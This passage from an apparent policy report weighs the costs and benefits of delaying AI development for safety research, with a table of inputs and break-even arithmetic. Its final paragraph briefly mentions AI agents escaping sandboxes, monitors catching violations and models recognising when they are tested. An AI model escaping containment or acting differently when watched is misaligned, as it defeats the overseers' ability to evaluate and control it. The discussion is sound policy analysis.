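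In the calculations by Jones and Bostrom, the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive. This loss is enormous but finite, so the theorem doesn't apply. The problem returns if an analyst adds an unlimited number of future people, or fates worse than extinction. A board that receives such a calculation should ask how much of the total comes from its most extreme outcome, because if nearly all of it does, the result depends mostly on one assumption.

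### The inputs that decide the answer

| Input | What it affects most | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current death rate | Cost of delay | Yes, it is about 0.75% a year |
| Value of avoiding a small risk of death | Spending | Roughly, from wages and surveys; US estimates run from about $7 million to $16.5 million a life |
| How fast extra income loses value | Risk worth accepting for growth | Partly, from people's choices, but not at 50 times today's income |
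| Whether AI would bring major cures | Risk worth accepting, and cost of delay | Not yet; medical trials will gradually show |
| Probability of catastrophe | All three calculations | No, only by judgement |
| How much a year or a dollar of safety work lowers it | Spending and delay | Only indirectly |
| Weight of future generations | All three calculations | No, it is a moral choice, though polls can show what voters think |

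The inputs that people can measure well vary too little to change most decisions. Doubling the value assigned to a life doubles the benefit of a safety programme, but estimates of how well the programme works can differ by a factor of 20.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on both the probability of catastrophe and how much of that risk safety work can remove. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay has to remove 0.75 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% therefore needs safety researchers to eliminate 15% of it in that year. At a risk of 10%, they would need to eliminate 7.5% of it, and at 50%, only 1.5%. Two legislators who put the risk at 5% and 50% can both support the delay if they expect the extra year to remove a fifth of the risk.

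Researchers can't observe that fifth directly, but they can observe whether a year of work makes jailbreaks take longer to find, helps monitors catch more violations, or stops agents from leaving their sandboxes. Improvements in these measures may not lower the chance of catastrophe by the same proportion, especially if models recognise when they are being tested. But if a year of well-funded research improved none of them, it would be hard to argue that another year's delay would pass the test.
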